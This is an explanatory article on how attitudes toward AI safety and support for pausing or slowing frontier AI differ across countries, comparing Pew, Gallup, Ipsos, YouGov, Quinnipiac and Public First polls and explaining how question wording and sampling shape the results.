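# Cross-national differences in attitudes toward AI safety and calls for slowing AI development

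## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) differ between countries. So do responses to the argument that companies should build the most advanced AI systems more slowly because these could do grave harm, perhaps by escaping human control. Researchers have polled people about AI since at least 2014, and more recently they have run experiments and questioned specialists. Governments have stated their positions in strategies, speeches and summit declarations. The argument for slowing down became major political news in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and President Donald Trump resisted it, citing competition with China.

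### The vocabulary

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. Governments differ in how broadly they define it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses a broad definition. It defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This covers both a fraudster's use of a cloned voice and a program that nobody can switch off. Loss of control is a narrower idea, which the report's glossary defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

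Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can write, program, translate and do many other tasks. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was at the frontier in early 2023 but is now far behind it, so a person who wanted to slow "the most powerful AI" in 2023 had different models in mind from a person who wants the same today.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but the term is used loosely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes it as "vastly more capable than humans". Since September 2026 the White House has used the word for all AI, so an American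 official who uses it may mean an ordinary chatbot.

### Four attitudes

Headlines about public opinion often conflate four attitudes toward AI, though a person can hold any one of them without the others. Worry means expecting AI to make life worse. Belief in possible catastrophe means thinking AI could cause mass death or even human extinction. Support for regulation means wanting rules that bind developers. Support for slowing or stopping means wanting AI capabilities to improve more slowly, or not at all for a time.

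A hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio expects AI to take over her invoices and then her job. She thinks AI wiping out humanity is science fiction. She wants the law to require AI companies to pass an outside safety check, as it does elevator makers. But she does not want development to slow, because her sister has a cancer that AI might help treat and she assumes Chinese companies would continue anyway. The table compares her answers with the results of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults from late September.

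| Attitude | What the pollsters asked, in substance | American adults | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good | More harm |
| Possible catastrophe | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Not concerned |
| Regulation | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Support |
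| Slowing or stopping | What should American AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop pending a safety evaluation, 47% slow down | Neither |

Headlines could describe the same person as a critic of AI based on the harm question and a supporter based on the pace question. Many real respondents also had mixed views. Since 73% were concerned about human survival but only 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, at least 20% were concerned about survival without expecting more harm than good for themselves. Similarly, 86% backed mandatory standards and 25% had little or no concern about survival, so at least 11% backed the standards despite having little or no such concern.

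The survey questions measure these attitudes imperfectly. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can truthfully report being very concerned, so reported concern doesn't show how likely people think disaster is. The standards question mentions delay, but a respondent can accept delay to allow a safety check without wanting delay itself. People who call AI dangerous may also fear different things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

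Survey questions about worry also need to specify what people are worried about. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from around the world and cites a British one from May 2023 in which 64% expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, while 14% worried about their own current job. The review also found that people who want regulation may doubt the regulator. In 2023, 60% of British respondents to one survey thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI; in another, 68% had little or no confidence that it could do so effectively. Regulatory trust is the belief that a named government or body will regulate AI effectively, and it varies separately from the desire for regulation.

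Campaigners sometimes treat a lack of support for unregulated AI development as opposition to a race to superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a poll in which only 5% of Americans supported the existing state of unregulated development. Hardin reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, then announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure doesn't support that claim, because the other 95% presumably include people who are undecided and people who want both rules and fast progress. The relevant figure from the poll is the 64% who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

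### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the speed at which AI capabilities improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one in which companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm it, but training would continue. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable systems. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not ask anyone to stop using existing products or give up other AI research, and the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* stress that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

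A ban is a prohibition on building a given kind of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence fits this definition because it calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Its signatories disagree about the label, however. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Poll respondents who hear the word "ban" over the telephone may also take it to mean very different things.

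This distinction affects how to read the American results. The 30% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted companies to stop had chosen a halt pending a safety evaluation, which is closer to a pause than a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, summed up its own poll as showing that the public wants to slow AI, not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of Americans found the pace too fast. That judgment is close to support for a slowdown, but a respondent can hold it and still dislike every available way of slowing AI.

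Who else must comply matters as much as how strict the measure is. A unilateral measure binds one company or country, while a mutual one also binds its rivals. Suppose one company leads its rivals by three months and pauses alone for six. The rivals catch up after three months and are three months ahead when the company resumes work. They then build the most capable systems about three months later than the company would have without the pause. This is the core of the race argument, the claim that a country cannot slow its AI development because a rival would gain the lead. The signatories of the 2023 letter tried to answer it by asking for a pause that was verifiable and included "all key actors".

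Amodei's plan has a step of each kind. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the rate of progress would come from coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, from agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists further voluntary actions by Anthropic. The bookkeeper, who objects to slowing because she expects China to carry on, might well accept a slowdown that China had verifiably joined. If a pollster asks only whether AI should slow down, the bookkeeper has to guess which kind of slowdown the question means.

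### Publics and elites

A country's public and its elite may disagree about AI. "Elite" here means the officials, legislators, leading researchers, company heads and state media with unusual influence on AI policy. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For AI's effect on the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%.

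In the United States, public opinion also differs from government policy. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but slightly fewer than half of adults in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported rated competing with China as highly important. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Elections may not close this gap, because people vote on many issues at once and few Americans think that either party handles AI better. A voter who wants slower development therefore has no obvious way to vote for it. The elite is also divided. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, which put three company heads at odds with the president.

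In a one-party state, no rival party can campaign on the public's worries, and the government supervises much of the news people get about AI. A wide gap between public and elite opinion could therefore persist unnoticed. The gap could also be small because people have heard little besides the official view, or look small because respondents give pollsters the answer that feels safe. Such governments do watch for discontent, such as anger over lost jobs, and may act on it without an election. These are general expectations about one-party states, and whether they hold for AI needs to be tested.

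### The instruments

For a probability sample, pollsters choose people at random from the whole population, for example by picking random addresses or telephone numbers. Done well, such a sample can establish what share of a population gives a particular answer to a question at a given time. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually online. Pollsters then weight the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more. This corrects for measured differences such as age or education, but not for unmeasured ones. For example, people who like filling in online forms may also like AI more than others do. An opt-in panel can therefore provide a rough estimate, whose accuracy depends on the weighting.

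The margin of error expresses how far a result might be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level. *Trump and AI* (2026) was an online poll of 1,007 likely American voters from web panels, 76% of whom put safety ahead of innovation. With *p* at one half, the formula gives 3.1 percentage points. The pollsters stated 4.0, which is what a random sample of about 600 would give, probably because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The margin is larger for comparisons between countries. With 1,000 random respondents in each of two countries, a gap of up to about 4.4 points could be due to chance.

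A poll's margin of error does not account for the wording of a question or the choice of whom to ask. In *Trump and AI*, 52% of likely voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 29% were not sure. Ortutay and Sanders reported a poll of all adults in which 67% disapproved. Dreksler and colleagues warn that simple changes of terminology can produce vastly different answers, a problem that grows when the questionnaire must also be translated.

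Reports that cover many countries often give the median national result. The Stanford chapter cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Each median is the thirteenth of the 25 national results, ranked from lowest to highest. A country of five million people counts as much as one of a billion, so 53% is the result in the middle country, not the share of the world's people who trust the EU.

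In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question or an argument, so a difference in the answers beyond the margin of error must come from the version. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 poll in which American voters saw arguments for both international and national regulation of AI, and preferred international rules by 41% to 24%. Adding a comparison group that saw no arguments would make such a poll an experiment and show whether the arguments changed people's answers. An experiment can show that a particular wording changes answers on the day, but the effect may not last once people hear the other side.

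Surveys of AI experts show only what the respondents think. There is no complete register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so the results depend on whom the researchers invited and who replied.

Official statements need to be interpreted rather than counted. They can show what a government or company has chosen to put on record and when its language changed, but not what its leaders privately believe or will do. Those who issue statements also have interests. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Being named in a document may also indicate less support than it seems to. China is among the countries with a nominee on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy, so China's presence there is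 not evidence that it favors a slowdown.

### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, publishes a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later names it as a forerunner of the 2025 statement on superintelligence.
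- **November 2023:** Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Summits follow in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its statement for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for slower development of frontier AI. Altman and Musk respond favorably, and Trump resists.

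## Worry and optimism about AI in multi-country surveys

Multi-country surveys on AI mostly measure worry and optimism, and few cover catastrophe or the pace of development. Headline results that seem to contradict each other can both be right, because a large part of the world's population is both excited and concerned about AI, and pollsters count these people in different ways. On September 17, 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organization, published results from 37 countries in which concern about AI was generally more common than excitement. Five days later, the American polling company Gallup published results, also from 37 countries, in which optimism outweighed concern.

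### Concern, excitement and jobs

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the best documented of these surveys, which Pew carried out in 25 countries in 2025. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 of the countries between January 8 and April 26. It interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, most of them rich, and face to face in ten, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and used a randomly recruited online panel in Australia. In the United States, 5,023 members of Pew's own randomly recruited panel answered in June.

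Pew asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In the American questionnaire, which Pew Research Center (2026) reprinted with newer results, Pew rotated the first two answers so that their order wouldn't bias the results.

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports survey results from 25 countries. Across these countries, a median of 34% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%), and lowest in South Korea (16%). Equal concern and excitement was the most common answer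 in 15 countries, and "more excited" was not the most common answer in any.

Pew repeated the question in 2026 and added one about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, and pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. The technology news site TechSpot reports in *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) that a median of 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited.

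Pew questioned 3,488 Americans in late June. The answers from other countries probably come from its spring survey round, which Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes as a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews. Interviews for Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) ran from February 8 to May 13. If the answers from other countries do come from the spring round, everyone responded before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, so his call could not have affected the results.

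The jobs question asked whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. The medians were 46% fewer, 13% not much difference, 9% more and 25% not sure. According to TechSpot, job loss was the prevailing expectation in 34 countries. Of the other three, Nigeria had 27% expecting more jobs and 26% fewer, while in Thailand and the Philippines more people chose "not sure". Expectations of job loss were highest in South Korea and Australia, both at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary of the same survey by the Russian news site АПН, adds 68% for Greece, 61% for both Canada and Britain, and 60% for France. It also reports that in every country more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it.

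In South Korea, the overall level of concern about AI was a poor guide to specific expectations. In 2025, the country had the smallest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's survey. A year later, South Koreans were tied with Australians as the most convinced that AI would destroy jobs, and South Korea had the largest share expecting a wider gap between rich and poor (54%). Many Koreans may expect AI to eliminate jobs and still find it exciting, since 61% said in 2025 that they were equally concerned and excited, more than in any other country.

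Attitudes also vary widely within countries. In Greece in 2025, 59% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of people under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea. In Britain, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But TechSpot reports that in 2026 the people most aware of AI were also more worried about its effect on jobs.

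### Asia and the West

In several surveys, people in rich Western countries are more worried about AI than people in much of Asia. The longest-running evidence comes from Ipsos, a market research company that polls people online about "products and services using artificial intelligence". Its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries, found that an average of 52% agreed that such products excited them and 53% agreed that they made them nervous. People in Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the most excited. Stanford HAI reports that in those three countries and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

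China was not among Pew's 25 countries, but Ipsos polled there in 2024, and 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 80% in Indonesia, 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States. Online samples in China and Indonesia include too many urban and educated people, so 83% is not a reliable figure for the whole Chinese population. The 44-point gap between China and the United States is still far too wide to be due to chance.

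A newer survey by Public First, a British research company, fits the Western half of this pattern. It polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that respondents in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic. The balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse was most negative in the United States and Canada.

In Pew's 2025 survey, relatively few people in Japan, India and South Korea were more concerned than excited about AI, but few were more excited than concerned either. The share who were more concerned was 28% in Japan, 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, all below the median. The share who were more excited was 16% in Japan and India and 22% in South Korea, no higher than in Sweden. Japan and South Korea stand out for how many people said they were equally concerned and excited. India's 19% is low partly because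 roughly one in four Indians gave no answer. Among those who did answer, about 26% were more concerned than excited.

Indonesia looks different in each survey. Ipsos found it to be one of the most excited countries, but in Pew's survey only 14% of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, almost the same share as in Britain. The British polling company YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade. Indonesians were the most likely to describe themselves as cautious, at 34% (*AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*). Someone can consistently give all three answers if they are excited by AI products, feel as much concern as excitement about AI in daily life, and approach the next ten years with caution, but a reader who saw only one of the surveys would get the wrong idea of Indonesia.

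| Country | More concerned (Pew 2025) | Equally both (Pew 2025) | More excited (Pew 2025) | Expect fewer jobs (Pew 2026) | From another survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 71% | 39% see more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos 2024) |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 61% | 40% see more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos 2024) |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 61% | 25% feel concerned (YouGov) |
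| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 60% | 27% feel concerned, 30% cautious (YouGov) |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 76% | – |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | – | 80% see more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos 2024); 34% feel cautious (YouGov) |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 26% | – |
| China | – | – | – | – | 83% see more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos 2024) |

Each column covers a different survey question, so percentages are comparable only within a column. For example, the share of Americans who saw more benefits than drawbacks (39%) is not directly comparable with the share who were more excited than concerned (10%).

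Some countries don't fit the pattern. Brazil is not a rich country, yet Brazilians were nearly as concerned as Americans in 2025. Israel is rich, yet it was the most excited country in the survey, with 29% of respondents more excited than concerned and 21% more concerned than excited. In reports on the 2026 results, TechSpot names Israel as the only country where the mainly excited outnumber the mainly concerned, but АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. TechSpot may have left out differences small enough to be due to chance.

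### English-speaking countries and continental Europe

Opinion also differs within the West. In a nine-country survey by Mandate, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. These figures exclude people who think AI is harmless now but expect trouble later.

Pew's 2025 figures also show a gap between English-speaking countries and continental Europe, though with many exceptions. The share of people who were mainly concerned averaged about 46% in the four English-speaking countries (50% in the United States, 49% in Australia, 45% in Canada and 39% in Britain). It averaged about 37% in the nine countries of continental Europe, but ranged from 29% in Germany and 31% in Sweden to 47% in Greece and 50% in Italy, the same as in the United States. Britain's share was no higher than Spain's, and Germany's was closer to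 Japan's than to Italy's.

The gap almost disappears on other questions. In 2026, France and Britain were one point apart on whether AI would reduce the number of jobs. When YouGov asked how people felt about AI, 27% of the French said they were concerned, compared with 26% of Americans and 25% of Britons. The French were also among the most likely to say they were cautious, at 30%, behind the Poles at 33%. Overall, there is fair evidence that Americans and Australians are more worried than most continental Europeans. The evidence for Britain is mixed, since it is close to the United States in Mandate's figures but close to Spain and Poland in Pew's.

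The difference matters for campaigners because much of the public argument about AI risk takes place in English. A campaigner who knew only American polls would overestimate how uneasy Germans and Swedes are about AI in their daily lives. European countries also differ too much to be treated as one public, with a gap of 21 points between Italy and Germany.

### Why Gallup and Pew seem to disagree

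For Gallup, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, though Western countries expressed high levels of worry. By Gallup's count, positive feeling was more common than negative feeling in 34 of the 37. (TechSpot's count for Pew's job question was also 34 of 37, which is a coincidence.)

Differences in how the interviews were conducted are unlikely to explain the contrast with Pew, because Gallup was one of three organizations that directed the interviews for Pew's spring 2026 round. The choice of countries may explain part of it, since both surveys covered 37 countries but not necessarily the same ones. But the largest difference is probably in how each pollster treats mixed feelings.

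A nurse in Seoul might like the software that drafts her patient notes but fear that her son, a translator, will lose his job. Each survey would classify her attitude toward AI differently.

| Survey | What it asks or compares | Where the nurse ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | More excited, more concerned, or equally both, about AI's increased use in daily life | In the middle group, "equally both" |
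| Gallup | The share with positive feelings against the share with negative feelings | On one side, or outside the comparison |
| Ipsos | Two separate statements: AI products make me excited; AI products make me nervous | In both groups |
| YouGov | Feelings about AI's role over the next decade, such as cautious, concerned, optimistic or excited | Perhaps under "cautious" |

Pew's question lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited about AI, but Pew's headline compares only those who lean one way or the other. In 2025, the median across the surveyed countries was 34% more concerned than excited and 16% more excited than concerned, a ratio of about two to one. The same medians could support an optimistic headline, because about 58% of people were at least as excited as concerned, or a pessimistic one, because about 76% were at least as concerned as excited.

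Now suppose a pollster asks the same people to choose a side. Let *c* be the share who were more concerned, *m* the share with mixed feelings and *e* the share who were more excited. If a fraction *f* of the mixed group leans positive, the optimists outnumber the pessimists when

*e* + *f* × *m* > *c* + (1 − *f*) × *m*, which means *f* > (*c* + *m* − *e*) / (2*m*).

With Pew's 2025 medians, a survey of the same people would find more optimism than concern if more than about 71% of the mixed group, or (34 + 42 − 16) / 84, leaned positive. The threshold is 45% in South Korea, 61% in Germany and 78% in Britain. In the United States, concern would still lead even if the whole mixed group leaned positive, because the 10% who were more excited and the 38% who were mixed add up to less than the 50% who were more concerned. The same is true of Italy and Brazil. In the other 22 countries, Pew's results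 are compatible with an optimistic result like the one Gallup reported.

Still, 71% is a high threshold, and Pew's results don't show that people with mixed feelings lean so strongly toward optimism. The subject of the question probably matters too. Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, which may remind people of changes they never asked for. A question about AI in general, or about its benefits, could bring to mind medicine and better tools. The subject also mattered within Ipsos' 2025 survey, where 59% of respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, yet about half said the products made them nervous. Many people evidently think AI is good on balance but still feel uneasy about it.

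Gallup also had to find wording that worked almost everywhere. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, was asking about AI in more than 140 countries in its 2026 World Poll, and that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. Microsoft sells AI products, which is a reason to read the exact wording carefully but not evidence that the results are wrong.

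Both organizations found the most worry in Western countries. The overall balance of worry and optimism depends heavily on the answers a pollster offers, but the finding that Americans are more worried than Koreans holds under more than one wording. The ranking is therefore more useful than the overall balance for comparing countries, although Indonesia's results show that it can shift too.

### Change over time

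Pew has asked Americans the same question since 2021. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then rose to 52% by August 2023. It was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of 5,023 and 3,488 people. American concern therefore rose sharply in 2023 and has hardly changed since, although the technology has improved greatly.

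Elsewhere there are only two readings, from 2025 and 2026. Between them, the share of people mainly concerned about AI rose from 45% to 50% in Canada, from 49% to 53% in Australia and from 48% to 52% in Brazil. Pew's samples outside the United States averaged about 1,180 people per country in 2025, and two random samples of that size can differ by about four points by chance. Canada's five-point rise is just beyond that, and the four-point rises in Australia and Brazil are borderline. These are also the countries that АПН singled out for having the highest concern in 2026, and a list of the highest scores tends to include countries whose latest result was high by chance.

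The rise in the median from 34% to 37% is even weaker evidence, because Pew expanded its survey from 25 countries to 37, and adding countries can change the median even if nobody changes their mind.

АПН reports that recent increases in concern came mainly from young adults, most visibly in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. In the United States, TechSpot reports that the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points in two years, to 71%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that this share rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% among people aged 18 to 29, and from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64. Older people are still more concerned about AI in general, but the difference between generations seems to be shrinking.

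People have also heard more about AI. In a year, the share who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 38% to 49% in Hungary and from 41% to 47% in Canada, but barely changed in the United States, from 47% to 48%.

Ipsos' trend looks more hopeful, with the average share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rising from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that many, but not all, of the 30 countries had become more positive since 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, the share rose even in some of the most skeptical countries, by ten points in Germany and France, eight in Britain and Canada, and four in the United States. But nervousness also rose in 2025, to 52%. The two trends are compatible for the same reason that the Gallup and Pew findings are. As people use AI more, they may see both more benefits and more reasons to worry.

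### From mood to AI safety

These questions measure general mood, not views on AI safety or on slowing AI development. Pew asks about AI in daily life, so an Italian who is more concerned than excited may be thinking only of unemployment.

In Public First's survey, loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns. But the fear of AI taking control can mean anything from an employer's software firing people without human review to the end of humanity, so people who share it may want very different policies, or none.

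In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll three months later, 77% wanted American AI companies to slow down or to stop pending a safety evaluation. If both polls are about right and opinion changed little over the summer, at least a quarter of American adults want slower development without being more concerned than excited. A country with few worried people could therefore have many supporters of a slowdown, so South Korea's 16% can't be used to predict how Koreans would answer a question about the pace of AI.

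## Public support for pausing or slowing AI

People's mood about AI is a poor guide to what they want done about it, so pollsters have to ask about that directly. In September 2026, the news organization Politico commissioned Public First to ask people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France. Views on a pause differed less between the six countries than mood did. But pollsters who asked different questions got very different results, even in the same country in the same month.

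### Six countries, one question

Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from September 13 to 15. It asked whether AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether they should keep building more powerful systems because of the benefits. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Molotov, 2026) reported that between 45.1% and 50.8% chose the pause, depending on the country, and between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted work to continue. The pause was the more popular choice in all six countries, but even its highest share was barely a majority.

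The poll also asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% of respondents called this risk at least moderate, while 22% to 33% thought it very low or nonexistent. These majorities depend on people who answered "moderate". Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans thought destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the American figure falls from 63% to 37%.

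In the United States, 17% of people thought destruction was almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. But the share of Americans who wanted a pause, 48%, was in the middle of the range.

The timing may have raised support, since fieldwork began the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown and five days after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger. The warnings also made news in Britain, prompting YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But Americans' answers to repeated questions hardly changed. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reported the results of a YouGov poll for The Economist in May. In early October, the same two organizations again found 71%, this time among registered voters, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*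 (Hendrix, 2026). The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March (*More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, Bloomberg, 2026) and 53% in late September. These questions don't mention a pause, but the answers suggest that a few weeks of alarming news did not greatly change American opinion.

### Which gaps are real

The stated margin of error is 2.2 percentage points for each country, so the margin on a difference between two countries is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. A wider gap between France and Spain, for example, would probably be real if a reader had decided in advance to compare those two countries.

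Support for a pause differs by 5.7 points between the highest and lowest of the six countries. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same gap between two countries picked in advance, because these two are the most extreme of 15 possible pairs. If support were identical in all six countries, random samples of this size would still put the top country about 2.8 points above the bottom one on average, and more than 4.5 points above it one time in 20. Sampling error alone would therefore rarely produce a 5.7-point gap, but the gap probably overstates the true difference, because sampling error tends to raise the highest result and lower the lowest.

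The 4.5-point threshold may be too low, because the 2.2-point margin of error assumes a simple random sample of about 2,000 people and makes no allowance for weighting. *Trump and AI* reports a margin for its 1,007 respondents equal to that of a random sample of about 600. If Public First's survey lost precision at the same rate, the threshold would rise to about 5.8 points, and the results would be compatible with equal support for a pause in all six countries.

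The 9.2-point gap in the share who wanted work to continue is too wide for that explanation, as is the ten-point gap in the share who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction. The six publics therefore differ more clearly in how many people want to continue than in how many want to pause. The rest, including about a fifth of Americans, chose neither.

### Different moods, similar answers

In the 2025 Pew survey by Poushter and colleagues, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in the United States. This 21-point difference is much larger than the difference in views on a pause, which is at most 5.7 points.

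Part of the answer is that national moods differ less than they appear to. Pew's figure leaves out people who are equally concerned and excited. Including them raises it to 90% in Canada, 88% in the United States, 85% in Britain and 84% in France, and shrinks the gap between Americans and the French from 15 points to four. Public First offered no middle position, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or decline to answer.

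The words "good enough" may also have raised support for the pause. Germans who like today's translation and search tools could agree that they are good enough without giving them up, so even someone more excited than concerned about AI in daily life could choose the pause. The answer options, as Anadolu Agency reported them, also did not specify who would have to pause. A respondent who objects to a pause by her own country's companies could have imagined one that also bound China. These explanations are plausible, but the poll did not test them.

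All six countries are rich Western democracies, so the results can't be generalized to Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, China or any African country. Researchers have surveyed students in China about AI risk, but students are not the general public. Surveying people in more countries would be feasible. In autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online for Google in each of 21 countries, including India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil.

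### Two German polls in the same week

YouGov polled 2,161 eligible German voters from September 11 to 14, almost the same days as the Politico poll. The news agency epd's *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) reported that 64% supported temporarily halting development of especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubted that the risks could be adequately controlled. Twenty percent opposed it, and 17% didn't know.

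In the Politico poll, German support for a pause was at most 50.8%. That is at least 13 points lower than in the YouGov poll, a difference more than twice the gap between the most and least supportive of the six countries. The most likely reason is that YouGov asked people to suppose that experts had serious doubts, in which case even someone who thinks AI is safe could agree to stop. Public First's question included no such condition and mentioned an argument against a pause, the benefits of more advanced AI.

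YouGov found that 64% of Germans would want their leaders to pause AI development if experts gave a serious warning. The share who want a pause today may be lower, because some of these respondents may not think that condition has been met. Support was broad, at 72% among Green voters, 63% among voters for the conservative Union parties and 61% among supporters of the far-right AfD.

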